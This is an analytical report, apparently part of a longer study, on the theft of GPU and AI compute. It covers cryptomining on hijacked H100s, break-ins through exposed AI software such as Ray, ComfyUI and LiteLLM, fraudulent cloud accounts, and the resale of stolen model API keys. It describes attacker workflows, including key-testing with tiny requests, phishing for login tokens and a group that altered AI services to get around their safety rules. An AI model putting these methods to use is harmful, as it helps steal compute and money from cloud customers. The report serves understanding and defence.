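
The rental price is a convenient measure of the owner's loss, but the cash cost of the same 576 GPU-hours can be far lower or higher. If the victim owns the H100s and they would otherwise have sat idle, the only immediate cost is electricity. Eight cards drawing 700 watts each for 72 hours use about 400 kilowatt-hours, which cost $40 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, plus cooling.

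If the thief instead starts the eight H100s on the victim's account with a large cloud, at $7 to $11 an hour each, the bill would be $4,000 to $6,300. NewsBTC's *Hyperscalers List GPUs at Nearly 2× the GPU-Cloud Price, Fluence Research Finds* (2026), a press release, reports that committing to three years in advance cuts the median price by 48%. A customer with such a commitment has already agreed to pay for the hours, so mining on those machines adds nothing to the bill, but the customer loses the work the machines would have done.

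The work an owner loses can be worth more than the stolen hours. Training jobs usually divide each step among several GPUs and wait for the slowest to finish. If a mining program takes half the time of one GPU in a group of eight, the whole job may run at half speed. In that case, the owner loses four GPU-hours of work for every half GPU-hour the thief gains.

The owner may also be unable to buy replacement hours. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked had no block of 64 H100s or H200s to rent, and that customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a spot B200. Published rents can fail to reflect this kind of shortage. The price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100 index steady at between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March, but on-demand machines had sold out by February, so an owner who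 valued stolen hours at $2.80 could not then have replaced them on demand at that price. Over the same months, the usual range for one-year contracts rose from $1.50–$2.05 to $2.00–$2.70.

Investigation and repair add a cost that doesn't depend on how much the thief mined. An intruder who could run a mining program could often read data or copy passwords too. Lang describes TeamTNT's scripts collecting cloud credentials from infected machines, which could give the group access to stored files and, if the permissions were broad enough, let it start more machines. The victim has to find out what the intruder reached, replace the credentials and often rebuild the servers. A week of one engineer's time on this work would usually cost more than the $2,400 of GPU time in the example.

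### Mining or resale

A thief can also rent the stolen GPUs to someone else. This earns more than mining when the rent left after discounts, commissions and hours without a customer exceeds the mining income. At the May median, the thief had to keep more than 39% of the market rent ($1.63 ÷ $4.18). In the autumn, keeping 16% of the price for completed rentals was enough ($0.43 ÷ $2.74).

Honest owners usually earn more than either figure. According to MiningBoard's *GPU Mining vs AI Rental*, they keep 80% to 85% of the rent on three marketplaces, and their machines are typically rented out 60% to 85% of the time, so they receive 48% to 72% of what constant rental would bring before fees. A thief who had to halve the price to attract buyers would receive 24% to 36%, and would have earned more from mining in May but more from reselling in the autumn.

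MiningBoard's daily figures show the same gap for owners in November:

| Card | Mining, per day | Renting out, per day |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | $3.37 | $8.39 |
| H100 NVL | $12.66 | $50.98 |
| B200 | −$1.90 | $150.64 |

The B200's mining figure looks wrong. Basu's speed bands put B200s at 700 TH/s or more, enough to earn at least $13 a day from Pearl at the rate MiningBoard was showing, so the site may have had no Pearl result for that card. Renting out a B200 would still earn far more than mining with it.

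A thief could also resell time on stolen H100s as model access, by running a freely available language model and charging by the token. SemiAnalysis reported paying an average of about $5 per million tokens for its own use of AI. At that price, the thief would match November's mining income by selling 86,000 tokens an hour from each H100, or 24 a second. An obscure service with a less capable model would earn less per token, but even at 50 cents per million, the thief would need to sell only about 240 tokens a second from each GPU. An H100 can produce that many when it answers many users at once, so the difficulty is finding enough users.

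A thief who has stolen only an API key for a commercial model can't use it to mine cryptocurrency, because the key can only run the model. The owner pays full price for every token the thief uses, so a thief who resells tokens at a quarter of that price costs the owner $4 for each dollar earned.

Mining still pays better when access is likely to be brief. According to another Trend Micro paper, an attacker can profit from only a few hours on a hijacked machine, whereas information theft usually takes longer to pay. If a mining program stops without warning, the thief loses only the income from the missing hours, but a paying customer whose job disappears will complain or leave. Mining also suits hardware that renters don't want. MiningBoard reports that Vast.ai's consumer tier requires at least 12 gigabytes of graphics memory and that there is little demand for AMD cards.

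The thief also has to sell the coins. In CoinGecko's *PEARL Price* snapshot from early November, buyers on the seven exchanges listed were bidding for about $107,000 worth of Pearl within 2% of the market price. Selling the few hundred dollars' worth mined on eight H100s would not affect the price. A thief with 1,000 H100s would mine about $10,000 worth a day at the mid-November rate and would have to sell more carefully.

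### Rising rents

GPU rents rose for much of 2026. SemiAnalysis put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March. On 7 September, Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity, listed the H100 at $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Ornn listed the H200 at $4.56 and the B200 at $6.75. By 28 November the B200 had reached $9.52 and the newer B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The indices use different methods, so part of the B200's apparent rise may come from the change of source.

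A thief who resells GPU time at a fixed fraction of the market rent earns more when rent rises. At 30%, a B200-hour would have brought in $2.03 in September and $2.86 in late November. Higher rent doesn't raise a miner's revenue, because the network pays the same number of coins for the same share of the work.

Higher rents can help miners indirectly by drawing cards from mining to AI work, which lowers the network's hash rate and gives each remaining miner a larger share. This did not protect Pearl's miners in 2026, when many more machines joined than left. After the spring rush, Tom's Hardware put an RTX 5090's mining revenue at $17.19 a day. By mid-November, MiningBoard put the card's mining profit at $3.94 a day after electricity, compared with $10.70 from renting it out.

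## Break-ins through exposed AI software

Low mining revenue matters less to an intruder who breaks into servers automatically, because each extra machine costs almost nothing to add. Since late 2023, several groups have broken into servers that run AI software this way. Owners often leave these servers reachable from the internet, and some of the servers contain GPUs.

### How a break-in proceeds

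Intruders usually get in through a service, a program that waits for requests from other computers. AI teams run many services, including ones that split training jobs among machines, generate images, or pass questions to language models. If a service answers anyone on the internet, an intruder can find it by sending a short request to a long list of addresses and seeing which ones reply. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes one such list, found on an attacker's server, with 105,210 addresses in the clouds of Amazon, Google and Oracle.

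The intruder then has to make the service run a program the intruder has chosen. A programming mistake may allow this, or the service may be designed to run any code it receives. The program gets the same powers as the service, including its access to files, passwords and GPUs.

The first program attackers run usually surveys the machine. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes scripts that checked for at least four processor cores and, in later versions, eight. One script applied the label "VERY GOOD BOY" to a machine with eight cores and full administrator rights.

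Other intruders have often found the same server already, so the next step is to remove their miners. The scripts that Lumelsky and Elbaz recovered stopped known mining programs and any other program that used more than a quarter of the processor, including the victim's own work. They then blocked the server from reaching rivals' mining pools.

The intruder installs a miner under the name of a routine system program and arranges for it to restart if the owner stops it or reboots. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis that an AI agent wrote for a small security blog, examines a program whose only purpose is to keep other malicious software running. The program sets up five ways to restart itself after a reboot.

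Finally, the hijacked machine helps to find others. It may try its stored passwords and keys on neighbouring machines, or scan the internet for more open services. A group of hijacked machines under one operator's control is called a botnet, and it can grow without further effort from the operator.

### Why AI software is left open

Ray is an open-source framework for running AI jobs across a group of machines, or cluster. Its developers assumed a private network where everyone who can reach the cluster is trusted. One of Ray's services accepts code and runs it as a job. On the clusters that intruders hijacked, this service required no password. The intruders then used Ray's own scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, to send their cryptocurrency miner to every machine in the cluster.

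Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a flaw. They describe it as a design feature that is safe on a strictly controlled network, and tell users that security "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". Three public catalogues of software weaknesses, run by MITRE, the US standards agency NIST and Google, list it anyway. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work for the security company Oligo, also consider it a flaw. Oligo sells protection for running software, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

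Owners who follow the maintainers' guidance are safe from this attack, as the maintainers say, but many owners don't follow it. Those owners had no corrected version to install, because the maintainers saw nothing to repair. Requiring a password by default would protect people who never read the guidance, though it would add a step for people who had already isolated their machines. After two years of break-ins, the argument for the password looks stronger.

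Other AI programs run users' code for similar reasons. ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, lets people install add-ons written by other users, and some of these run any code they are given. The risk is modest on a home computer but serious on a public server. Censys found that when a server had none of these add-ons, the attackers' software could often install one through ComfyUI's add-on manager. Kestra, which runs sequences of tasks automatically, has a login, but a flaw discovered in 2026 let strangers bypass it and run their own tasks.

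Haste is probably another cause. Someone paying for a GPU by the hour wants to start immediately, and the quickest way to reach it from a laptop is to open the service to everyone. Censys notes that many ComfyUI installations run on rented cloud machines and often have no login. Owners are also slow to install security fixes. *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reported that one botnet was probably entering servers through a flaw that the software's developers had fixed in April.

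### Exposed machines and compromised ones

Oligo saw the first attacks on Ray in late 2023 and made them public in March 2024. It named them ShadowRay and called them the first known campaign against AI workloads. The intruders mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data. In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign by different people, ShadowRay 2.0, which may have begun as early as September 2024. The code-hosting site GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but by 10 November they were distributing their software through GitHub, a similar site. GitHub removed those files a week later, and the attackers put up new ones the same day.

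The figure most often cited for ShadowRay 2.0, 230,000, is the number of Ray servers reachable from the internet, not the number broken into. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and confirm only that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised. They don't estimate how many machines the campaign hijacked.

Their figures for the first campaign are also imprecise. They say in one place that thousands of exposed servers had been compromised by 2024, and in another that only thousands had been exposed. If both are right, intruders had compromised a large share of all exposed Ray servers, which is possible but would be remarkable. A caption describes growth to 200,000 exposed servers as tenfold, which implies about 20,000 at the start, but the text gives a "few thousand". The number clearly rose a great deal, partly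 because more people were using Ray and perhaps also because researchers had added decoys.

For ComfyUI, the evidence of actual break-ins is better because it comes from the attacker's own records. Censys came across the attacker's server on 12 March 2026 and watched it fill with tools over the following days. A log of one scan, covering about 6,400 of the 105,210 listed addresses, shows how the number of targets shrank at each stage:

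| Result of one scan | Servers |
|---|---|
| ComfyUI answered | 624 |
| Add-on manager installed | 359 |
| Confirmed vulnerable | 214 |
| Successful break-ins logged | 97 |

There may have been fewer than 97 real victims. The scan covered only 6% of the list but found 624 ComfyUI servers, more than half as many as the roughly 1,000 that Censys could see on the whole internet after removing honeypots (decoy servers). Either the attacker tried the most likely addresses first, or many of the 624 were honeypots. The logs support the second explanation at least in part, because they show that the attacker ran into many honeypots. On the other hand, the scanner ran again every three to four hours, so the total over several weeks could have been well above 97.

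PoeLLM is the largest campaign with a known victim count. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, disclosed it in October 2026. According to Markovic's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026), the operation had been running since April and had hit more than 3,400 servers, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. Most of the servers appeared to run outdated versions of AI software such as Ollama, which runs language models on the owner's machine, or LiteLLM, an AI gateway. A gateway is a server that passes an organisation's requests to AI models and holds the keys used to pay for them.

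The operator controlled only some of these 3,400 servers at any one time. Kenney's *A Botnet Used Poetry To Mine Crypto From Over 3,000 Servers* (2026) reports a peak of nearly 2,200 infected servers in late June, with up to 800 active on any day. Mining software earns money only while it is running, so the daily figure better indicates how much computing power the operator was stealing.

The botnet is named for the way its machines find their operator's server. Each machine reads a poem posted on GitHub and converts four of its words into the four numbers of an internet address. The operator can move to a new server and redirect the whole botnet by changing those words. In *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026), Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs said that even advanced AI models would have no reason to flag the poem as malicious. He called the hijacked servers a "private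 army of AI-enabled proxies", through which the operator could attack others, but said that what the operator had achieved beyond mining and scanning for new victims was still under investigation.

Rogue Authority describes a similar program that has targeted exposed Ollama servers since mid-November by offering them a fake "model" containing mining software. Like PoeLLM, it finds its server through poems. The resemblance suggests a link between the two, though by then anyone could have read about the trick and copied it.

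### Keys as well as computing time

Intruders who mine cryptocurrency on an AI server often do other things there too. In August 2026, Microsoft published a stage-by-stage account of three break-ins, each at a single installation. The evidence came from security software that recorded which program started which, so these cases show the order of events more clearly than a count of infected machines can.

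The first victim was an exposed LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft concluded with high confidence that the intruder entered through it, probably by combining a flaw that could let a stranger past the login with one that let a logged-in user run commands. The intruder first collected keys and passwords, then downloaded a disguised program, checked the machine for rival miners, deleted the entries that would have restarted them, and prepared to mine Monero with XMRig or a similar program. The intruder then used a stolen database password to access the gateway's records of models and keys, and also left a way to log in again later.

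The second program the intruder broke into was Kestra. The intruder created a task that opened a command line, used it to read the settings of other programs on the same machine, and soon afterwards installed the cryptocurrency miner XMRig. Later the intruder returned to collect more data and stored it inside Kestra, which left fewer suspicious files.

In the third case, the victim ran RAGFlow, a program that lets language models search an organisation's documents. The intruder altered it so that whenever someone entered a key for an AI provider, the intruder received a copy. Microsoft found no miner, so it contradicts its own evidence when it lists "resource monetization" among the objectives common to all three cases.

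The order of events in the LiteLLM case makes economic sense. A gateway passes requests to models that run elsewhere, so it doesn't need a GPU, and mining Monero on its processors would earn little. The keys it holds may give access to accounts with large spending limits, and a thief can use the keys or resell them as cheap AI access. Mining brings in some extra money from a machine the intruder already controls.

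### Do intruders choose fast hardware?

The table lists the miners that each campaign installed, as a first test of whether attackers want GPUs in particular.

| Campaign | Victims | Processor miner | GPU miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | Ray clusters | Type of miner unspecified | Type of miner unspecified |
| ShadowRay 2.0, November 2025 | Ray clusters | XMRig | Rigel |
| ComfyUI, spring 2026 | Image-generation servers | XMRig | lolMiner |
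| Graphics-card campaign, spring 2026 | Personal computers | None reported | gminer, lolMiner, SRBMiner-MULTI |
| LiteLLM case, August 2026 | One AI gateway | XMRig or similar | None reported |
| Kestra case, August 2026 | One workflow server | XMRig | None reported |
| RAGFlow case, August 2026 | One document-search server | None | None |
| PoeLLM, April–October 2026 | Mostly LiteLLM and Ollama | XMRig | Unclear: "Iron" miner, hardware unspecified |

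XMRig appears in five of the eight rows, and also in break-ins through Langflow, a program for building AI applications. In one that Trend Micro describes, the attackers installed a customised version of XMRig and two separate mechanisms to reinstall it. Some attackers install only XMRig on a GPU server, which leaves the GPUs almost unused. This looks like a habit from years of hijacking ordinary cloud machines.

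Attackers who install XMRig on a gateway may still be interested in GPUs, because the gateway may not have one. Their choice of miner is informative only on systems that are likely to have a GPU, such as Ray clusters and ComfyUI servers. The 2025 and 2026 campaigns against these systems installed GPU miners as well as XMRig.

The best evidence of GPU mining on Ray comes from the cloud-security company Wiz, which lists the GPU miner Rigel among the tools of ShadowRay 2.0 and notes a switch to GPU-optimised miners in the second wave. Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that the attackers singled out clusters with A100s. They infer a hidden miner on one machine because 23.9 gigabytes of its GPU memory were in use while Ray's dashboard showed the GPU as idle. This is weak evidence on its own, because a loaded AI model waiting for requests also takes up GPU memory while the GPU is idle. The scripts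 checked for GPUs before installing GPU miners, which shows that the attackers used GPUs when they found them, but not that they passed over other machines.

The ComfyUI attackers targeted software that people usually run on powerful graphics cards. They mined Conflux, a smaller cryptocurrency, on those cards. An update that Censys examined in April reserved each Nvidia GPU for the attackers' miner, which locked out rivals and stopped the owner from generating images. This could alert the owner to the break-in, so the attackers must have valued the GPUs highly.

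QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a botnet, first seen in July 2026, that collected the addresses of ComfyUI, Ollama and similar services from a search engine for internet-connected machines and scanned them before all others. The botnet deliberately sought out AI software, but seems to have done so at least partly to harvest passwords and data. Attackers may also favour AI services because so many lack a login. PoeLLM's choice of targets fits that explanation. It scanned for the usual entry points of LiteLLM and of Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF. It infected hundreds of servers running Gotenberg or Gitea, a tool for managing code, although neither program needs a GPU.

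An intruder can break into an AI server without even knowing what it is. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes the mining program XMRig on an AI gateway rented from Amazon. Before the mining began, outside machines had tried many times to connect through the gateway's ordinary remote-login service, apparently by guessing passwords. Darktrace could not confirm that any guess succeeded, but thought this a plausible way in, and it would not have required using the AI software.

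The clearest case of attackers choosing victims by their hardware involved personal computers. In May 2026, Microsoft described a campaign that lured people with fake download pages for free utilities, including tools that monitor a computer's temperature, test its graphics card or remove graphics drivers. Search engines led victims to these pages, and in some cases AI chatbots appear to have recommended them. Microsoft linked more than 150 malicious web domains to the campaign from March onwards, but did not say how many computers the campaign had infected.

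Once installed, the software reported the model of the graphics card and whether it was a separate card or a weaker one built into the processor. It then downloaded one of three miners, all of which Microsoft describes as focused on GPUs, and paused it while the owner played a game. The lures were less precise than Microsoft suggests, since they also included PDFgear, a PDF editor, and K-Lite, video-playing software, which plenty of people with modest computers might want. The choice of miners is stronger evidence that the attackers targeted GPUs, since they did not mine on the processors.

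More attackers may start sorting the machines they hijack by speed. Flare's *Mycelium Framework* describes botnet software that assigns jobs based on what each machine can do, as a legitimate computing cluster would. An operator could use such software to reserve GPU machines for the work that pays best, although the software's capabilities are not evidence that the botnet is large.

Neglect therefore explains most server break-ins better than speed does. Attackers go where they can get in easily, and those who find GPUs increasingly bring the software to use them. Closing off exposed services would stop attackers whether or not they are looking for GPUs.

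### Pearl on stolen machines

Pearl should appeal to any intruder who finds an H100, but it is unclear whether anyone has mined it on stolen machines. The coin launched after the reported waves of ShadowRay 2.0 and after Censys had examined the ComfyUI attackers' tools, so the attackers' choice of Monero and Conflux doesn't show whether they would have preferred Pearl.

PoeLLM is the most interesting candidate for having mined Pearl. Tom's Hardware reported that it used two mining programs, XMRig and Iron, both of which connected to Kryptex. Contact with Kryptex was the main thing the first 900 victims had in common. Kryptex publishes figures on mining Pearl, but the ComfyUI attackers used the same service for Monero and Conflux, so the connection alone doesn't identify the coin. The graphics-card campaign could also have switched to Pearl, since its software downloaded a miner only when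 it was ready to start mining.

### How soon attackers arrive

To measure directly how quickly attackers break in, a researcher would put a new, unprotected server online and time the first successful break-in. The published figures on AI software mostly measure other things, such as how often attackers tried, but they give a rough idea of the speed.

The ComfyUI scanner started a new round every three to four hours. If each round covered about 6,400 addresses, as the one in the log did, scanning the whole list would take 16 or 17 rounds over two to three days. At that rate, this one attacker would scan a vulnerable server at one of those addresses within three days of it going online, and sooner if the log recorded only part of a round.

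*TrendAI™、脅威ハンティングを拡張し、AIインフラに対する実環境での悪用を動的に観測*, from the security company Trend Micro, gives a second estimate, based on decoy servers. It reports 1,180 attempts to exploit the company's Langflow decoys between May 2025 and July 2026. That is an average of two to three a day across all the decoys, though the attempts may have come in bursts. Three of the resulting intrusions, on two of the decoys, came from the same attacker, whose software installed a standard version of XMRig.

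Counts of this kind can include harmless visitors. GreyNoise's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* reports 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas 2025 from a campaign that probed Ollama servers and a text-messaging service. GreyNoise thought the visitors were probably security researchers or people seeking rewards for finding bugs, but a server's owner would have had trouble telling them from thieves by looking at the logs.

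Attackers sometimes visit a server before they attack it. In the RAGFlow case, Microsoft saw what may have been a test of the server several days before the intruder ran any code on it. An owner who noticed the test would have had time to take the server offline.

When a flaw becomes public, owners need to install the fix before mass scanning begins. LiteLLM's developers released a fix in April 2026. The first version of PoeLLM's poem appeared on 13 April, and after a short period of testing the operator began scanning widely in May, according to Markovic. That gave owners a few weeks at most to update. The botnet had reached its peak by late June.

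## Stolen cloud accounts and the resale of AI access

A thief with a working key to someone else's cloud account can use it to start new machines, without having to find an unprotected server. The key may also give access to paid language models, and since about 2024 thieves have built a trade in reselling that access.

### From a key to a bill

Cloud customers can start machines from a web page or have a program do it. The program identifies itself with an access key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Keys leak when developers publish code that contains them, or when an intruder reads them from a laptop or server. Many keys work without the phone code or other second check that protects a person's login.

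What the thief can do next depends on the key's permissions (the actions the owner has allowed it to perform) and the account's quotas (the provider's limits on how many machines of each kind it can run). Providers usually set separate quotas for each region, so a thief can get more machines by starting some in regions the owner never uses and may never check.

The charges build up by the hour, but many owners see them only when the monthly invoice arrives. Suppose an account's quota allows 64 H100s at $7 an hour each, the low end of what large cloud providers charge. A thief who starts them all on a Friday evening and goes unnoticed for 60 hours runs up a bill of $26,880.

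AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes an attack that began on 2 November 2025, in which intruders used stolen logins with nearly full administrative powers to enter several AWS customers' accounts. Their software looked up each account's quotas, then sent test requests that started no machines but confirmed that it could. Mining began within ten minutes of the first login.

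The intruders used two kinds of Amazon computing. On a service that runs containers (packaged programs) on machines Amazon manages, they created dozens of clusters, sometimes more than 50 in one attack, and requested ten copies of their miner at a time. On a service that rents out whole machines, they set up 14 groups, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. The groups would start with 280 machines in total and could grow to 13,986, though quotas would stop almost any account well before that maximum. The intruders then started more machines directly to use up any remaining quota.

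They also turned on a setting that protects the machines from accidental deletion, so the owner had to turn it off before deleting them. Finally, they created a user who could send email from the account, apparently for phishing.

The intruders seem to have wanted all the capacity the quotas allowed, including GPUs. They requested spot machines with GPUs and other AI chips, which suggests that they cared about speed, since a stolen account would have let them start any kind. But they also started ordinary machines at the standard price, and their container miner ran only on CPUs. Their list of AI machines included Amazon's Inf1 type, whose special chips ordinary mining programs can't use.

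AWS does not say how many customers the intruders hit or how much the attacks cost them. It reports more than 100,000 downloads of the malicious container, but one account could be responsible for many of them. For example, an account with 50 clusters running ten copies each could produce 500 downloads, and restarts could add more.

### Customers who never meant to pay

A fraudster can open a new account with no intention of paying, instead of taking over a real customer's. This doesn't require a stolen key, but new accounts usually have low quotas, so the fraudster must persuade the provider to raise them and to accept payment later.

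From January to August 2021, Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, registered numerous accounts with two cloud providers, using various names and the email addresses of companies he ran, including MultiMillionaire LLC, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. He told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, but no such company existed. When the providers asked about odd usage and unpaid balances, he deflected their questions.

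Parks obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing and mined nearly $1 million in Ether (Ethereum's coin), Litecoin, Monero and other cryptocurrencies. The providers lost about $3.50, at their own prices, for each dollar he mined. That is much closer to the $2.56 calculated earlier for Pearl on H100s than to Sysdig's $53 for Monero, perhaps because cloud GPUs could still mine Ether well in 2021. The providers' actual losses were probably lower, since their prices include profit and some of the machines might otherwise have sat idle.

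Parks boasted in a video that he had spent ten days writing a "really nice crypto script" and hadn't worked for the rest of the year. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024 and faced up to 20 years in prison, according to the same office's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. The judge left the amount of restitution to be decided later.

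In October 2019, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington announced 14 charges against Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, in *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. Prosecutors alleged that between October 2017 and February 2018 he opened accounts with Amazon and Google using the identity and credit card of a well-known California game developer, and the identities of a Texas resident and the founder of an Indian technology company. He allegedly persuaded the providers to give him more computing power and let him pay later. For a short time he was one of Amazon's largest users by volume. The developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud.

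The US charges were only allegations, but Ho later pleaded guilty to 12 charges in Singapore. The Star (2022) reported that a court there sentenced him to ten years in jail in June 2022 for obtaining about $5.4 million of cloud services. It identified the game developer as Marc Merrill, co-founder of Riot Games, and said Ho had charged about S$7 million to Merrill's American Express card.

The US prosecutors did not say how much the coins Ho mined were worth. They listed Bitcoin among them, but by 2017 mining Bitcoin on rented cloud machines could earn almost nothing, so most of his income must have come from other coins.

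Ho's sentence was about ten times as long as Parks's for roughly one and a half times as much computing. The courts were in different countries, and Ho had used real people's identities and charged one of them for the machines, whereas Parks had mostly used his own companies to hide his identity. Both men were mining before the current AI boom, so neither case shows how a court would treat stolen time on H100s.

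Free trials let fraudsters take a small amount of computing from each of many accounts, but they have to open the accounts automatically to make this worthwhile. In January 2023 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a group of miners had created more than 130,000 accounts across several cloud services. At its peak, the group opened three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, which gives users some free computing for testing code. Trials seldom include large GPUs, so a fraudster with 1,000 trials of eight processor cores each would have 8,000 cores, which are useful for mining Monero, but perhaps no accelerators.

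### What intruders want from cloud accounts

*Google Alerts Users About Malicious Actors Using Cloud for Cryptocurrency Mining* reports that 86% of compromised cloud machines in an early Google study, from 2021, were mining cryptocurrency. The study covered only 50 machines.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) gives newer and very different figures for incidents across several clouds that Google's security company, Mandiant, handled in the second half of 2025. Intruders targeted data in 73% of cases, and in 28% they showed signs of planning to extort the victim. Another 10% involved email fraud against businesses, and in 5% the intruders took over cloud services to attack others, for example by hosting phishing pages. Mining isn't among the categories listed.

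This doesn't mean that intruders have stopped mining. Companies tend to call in Mandiant when they fear they have lost data, and few would hire outside investigators to remove a miner. The choice of cases greatly affects the results. In Google's separate figures for its own cloud, intruders got in through software flaws in 44.5% of incidents, compared with 2% of Mandiant's. The same report describes intruders installing XMRig within about 48 hours of the announcement of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software.

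On Google's cloud, weak or missing passwords and keys accounted for 27.2% of break-ins in the second half of 2025, down from 47.1% in the first half. The share through software flaws rose from 2.9% to 44.5%. Google thinks its stricter default settings may have pushed intruders towards these flaws, but such a large rise in six months more likely reflects React2Shell and another serious flaw that became easy to exploit at around the same time. The password and key share could have fallen simply because there were so many more break-ins through software flaws.

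### How thieves resell a model

A company that uses a commercial language model sends its key with each request. The provider runs the model on its own accelerators, returns the answer and charges the key's owner for the tokens. A thief who has copied the key can resell access through a server that attaches the key to buyers' requests, forwards them to the provider and passes the answers back.

The buyer therefore needs only an ordinary computer, and the thief needs one cheap server. The GPUs stay in the provider's data centre and run normally. The provider gets paid for their use unless the victim successfully disputes the bill.

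LLMjacking also gives criminals access to the leading commercial models, which are available only through an account. A thief with a rack of stolen H100 GPUs can run only models that developers have released for download.

Sysdig dates the first published cases to mid-2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises that report and says that by 2026 intruders were using model keys, cloud logins, tokens for code-hosting sites and stolen login sessions. In several cases, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), the intruder turned on cloud language models that the victim had never enabled, which means that a company that has never bought AI can receive a large bill for it.

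Some thieves trick employees into handing over access. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) describes a group that invited employees to join a fake AI users' club. The club's web page sent them to the real provider's site, with instructions to copy a block of text from there and paste it into the club's form. The text contained a login token, so the group needed neither the employee's password nor the code from their phone.

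### Testing and grading keys

A stolen key may have expired, or may not give access to any model worth selling, so thieves test keys before using them. O RLY CYBER (2026), a security news account, summarises research by the monitoring company Datadog on how thieves test Amazon keys. The thieves' tools check that the key works, list the models it can reach in each region, and then send a tiny request with the reply capped at four tokens. The reply costs a small fraction of a cent, so the owner won't notice it on the bill. Some tools also check how much credit the account has, and some look specifically for Anthropic's Claude models.

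*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that held fake Amazon keys, each of which raised an alarm when someone tried it. Over six days from 29 August, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 of these keys. Each time, the thief tried the keys on Amazon's cheapest text-writing model within ten seconds. The machines all behaved the same way, and hrbrmstr concludes that they belonged to one operator.

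According to Heaton, Stony Brook University researchers hid working keys for Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 decoy software packages, which they put on eight public sites without advertising them. A bot tried one of the Amazon keys 7.86 seconds after publication. The OpenAI keys lay unused for weeks, until someone spent the whole balance in less than a day. The researchers think thieves had checked and resold the keys, and that buyers kept them until they needed them. The delay fits this explanation, but it could also mean that the first thief was slow to use the keys. Thieves drained only the AI keys that had unrestricted permissions.

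Keys that have been public for longer are worth less, at least to some thieves. Amazon watched criminals' AI agents attack decoys in October and early November 2026, and the agents sent their working notes along with their requests. Heaton reports that the agents graded each key by whether it worked and what it could access, and gave a low grade to any key that had been public for more than 30 days.

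### The marketplaces

In December 2024, Microsoft sued one of the early resale groups in a Virginia court, listing ten unidentified people as defendants. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announced that the company had since identified four of the alleged developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and alleges that its members collected customers' keys from public sources, altered the AI services to get around their safety rules, and sold access with instructions for making forbidden images. Users often made images of celebrities, including non-consensual sexual images.

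These customers paid for a way around the provider's rules as well as for cheap computing. A person who uses a stolen key also risks little if the provider notices the abuse and closes the account, because it belongs to someone else.

The lawsuit alarmed the group. Suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and one claimed that a rival's service had more than 3,500 users, though a person with a grudge is a poor source for that number. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators in the US and abroad. It also expected its action to deter similar activity, but other resale services were operating openly a year later.

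*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes silver.inc as a marketplace offering unauthorised access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. If its operator stole everything it sold, the owners would lose $1.67 to $2.50 for each dollar it took in.

Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. They ran decoys that looked like unprotected AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions. They say the attackers' work is split among a bot network that scans for open servers, a tester linked to silver.inc that tries out the models, and the marketplace itself. The tester usually arrived two to eight hours after a scan.

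That timing suggests the tester used the scanners' results, but does not show that the same people ran both. Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the operator may have been reading scan results that anyone can look up. Evidence from decoys also can't show how much of silver.inc's stock came from servers like these, or how many customers it had.

The 35,000 sessions measure overall interest in AI servers. Cohen and Fogel attribute them to several groups, and by late January a separate campaign made up 60% of the traffic. That campaign looked for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools, probably as a way into company networks. The daily average is uncertain. Pillar gives 972 sessions a day, which would fit a 36-day study, but 35,000 sessions over the study's 40 days would average 875.

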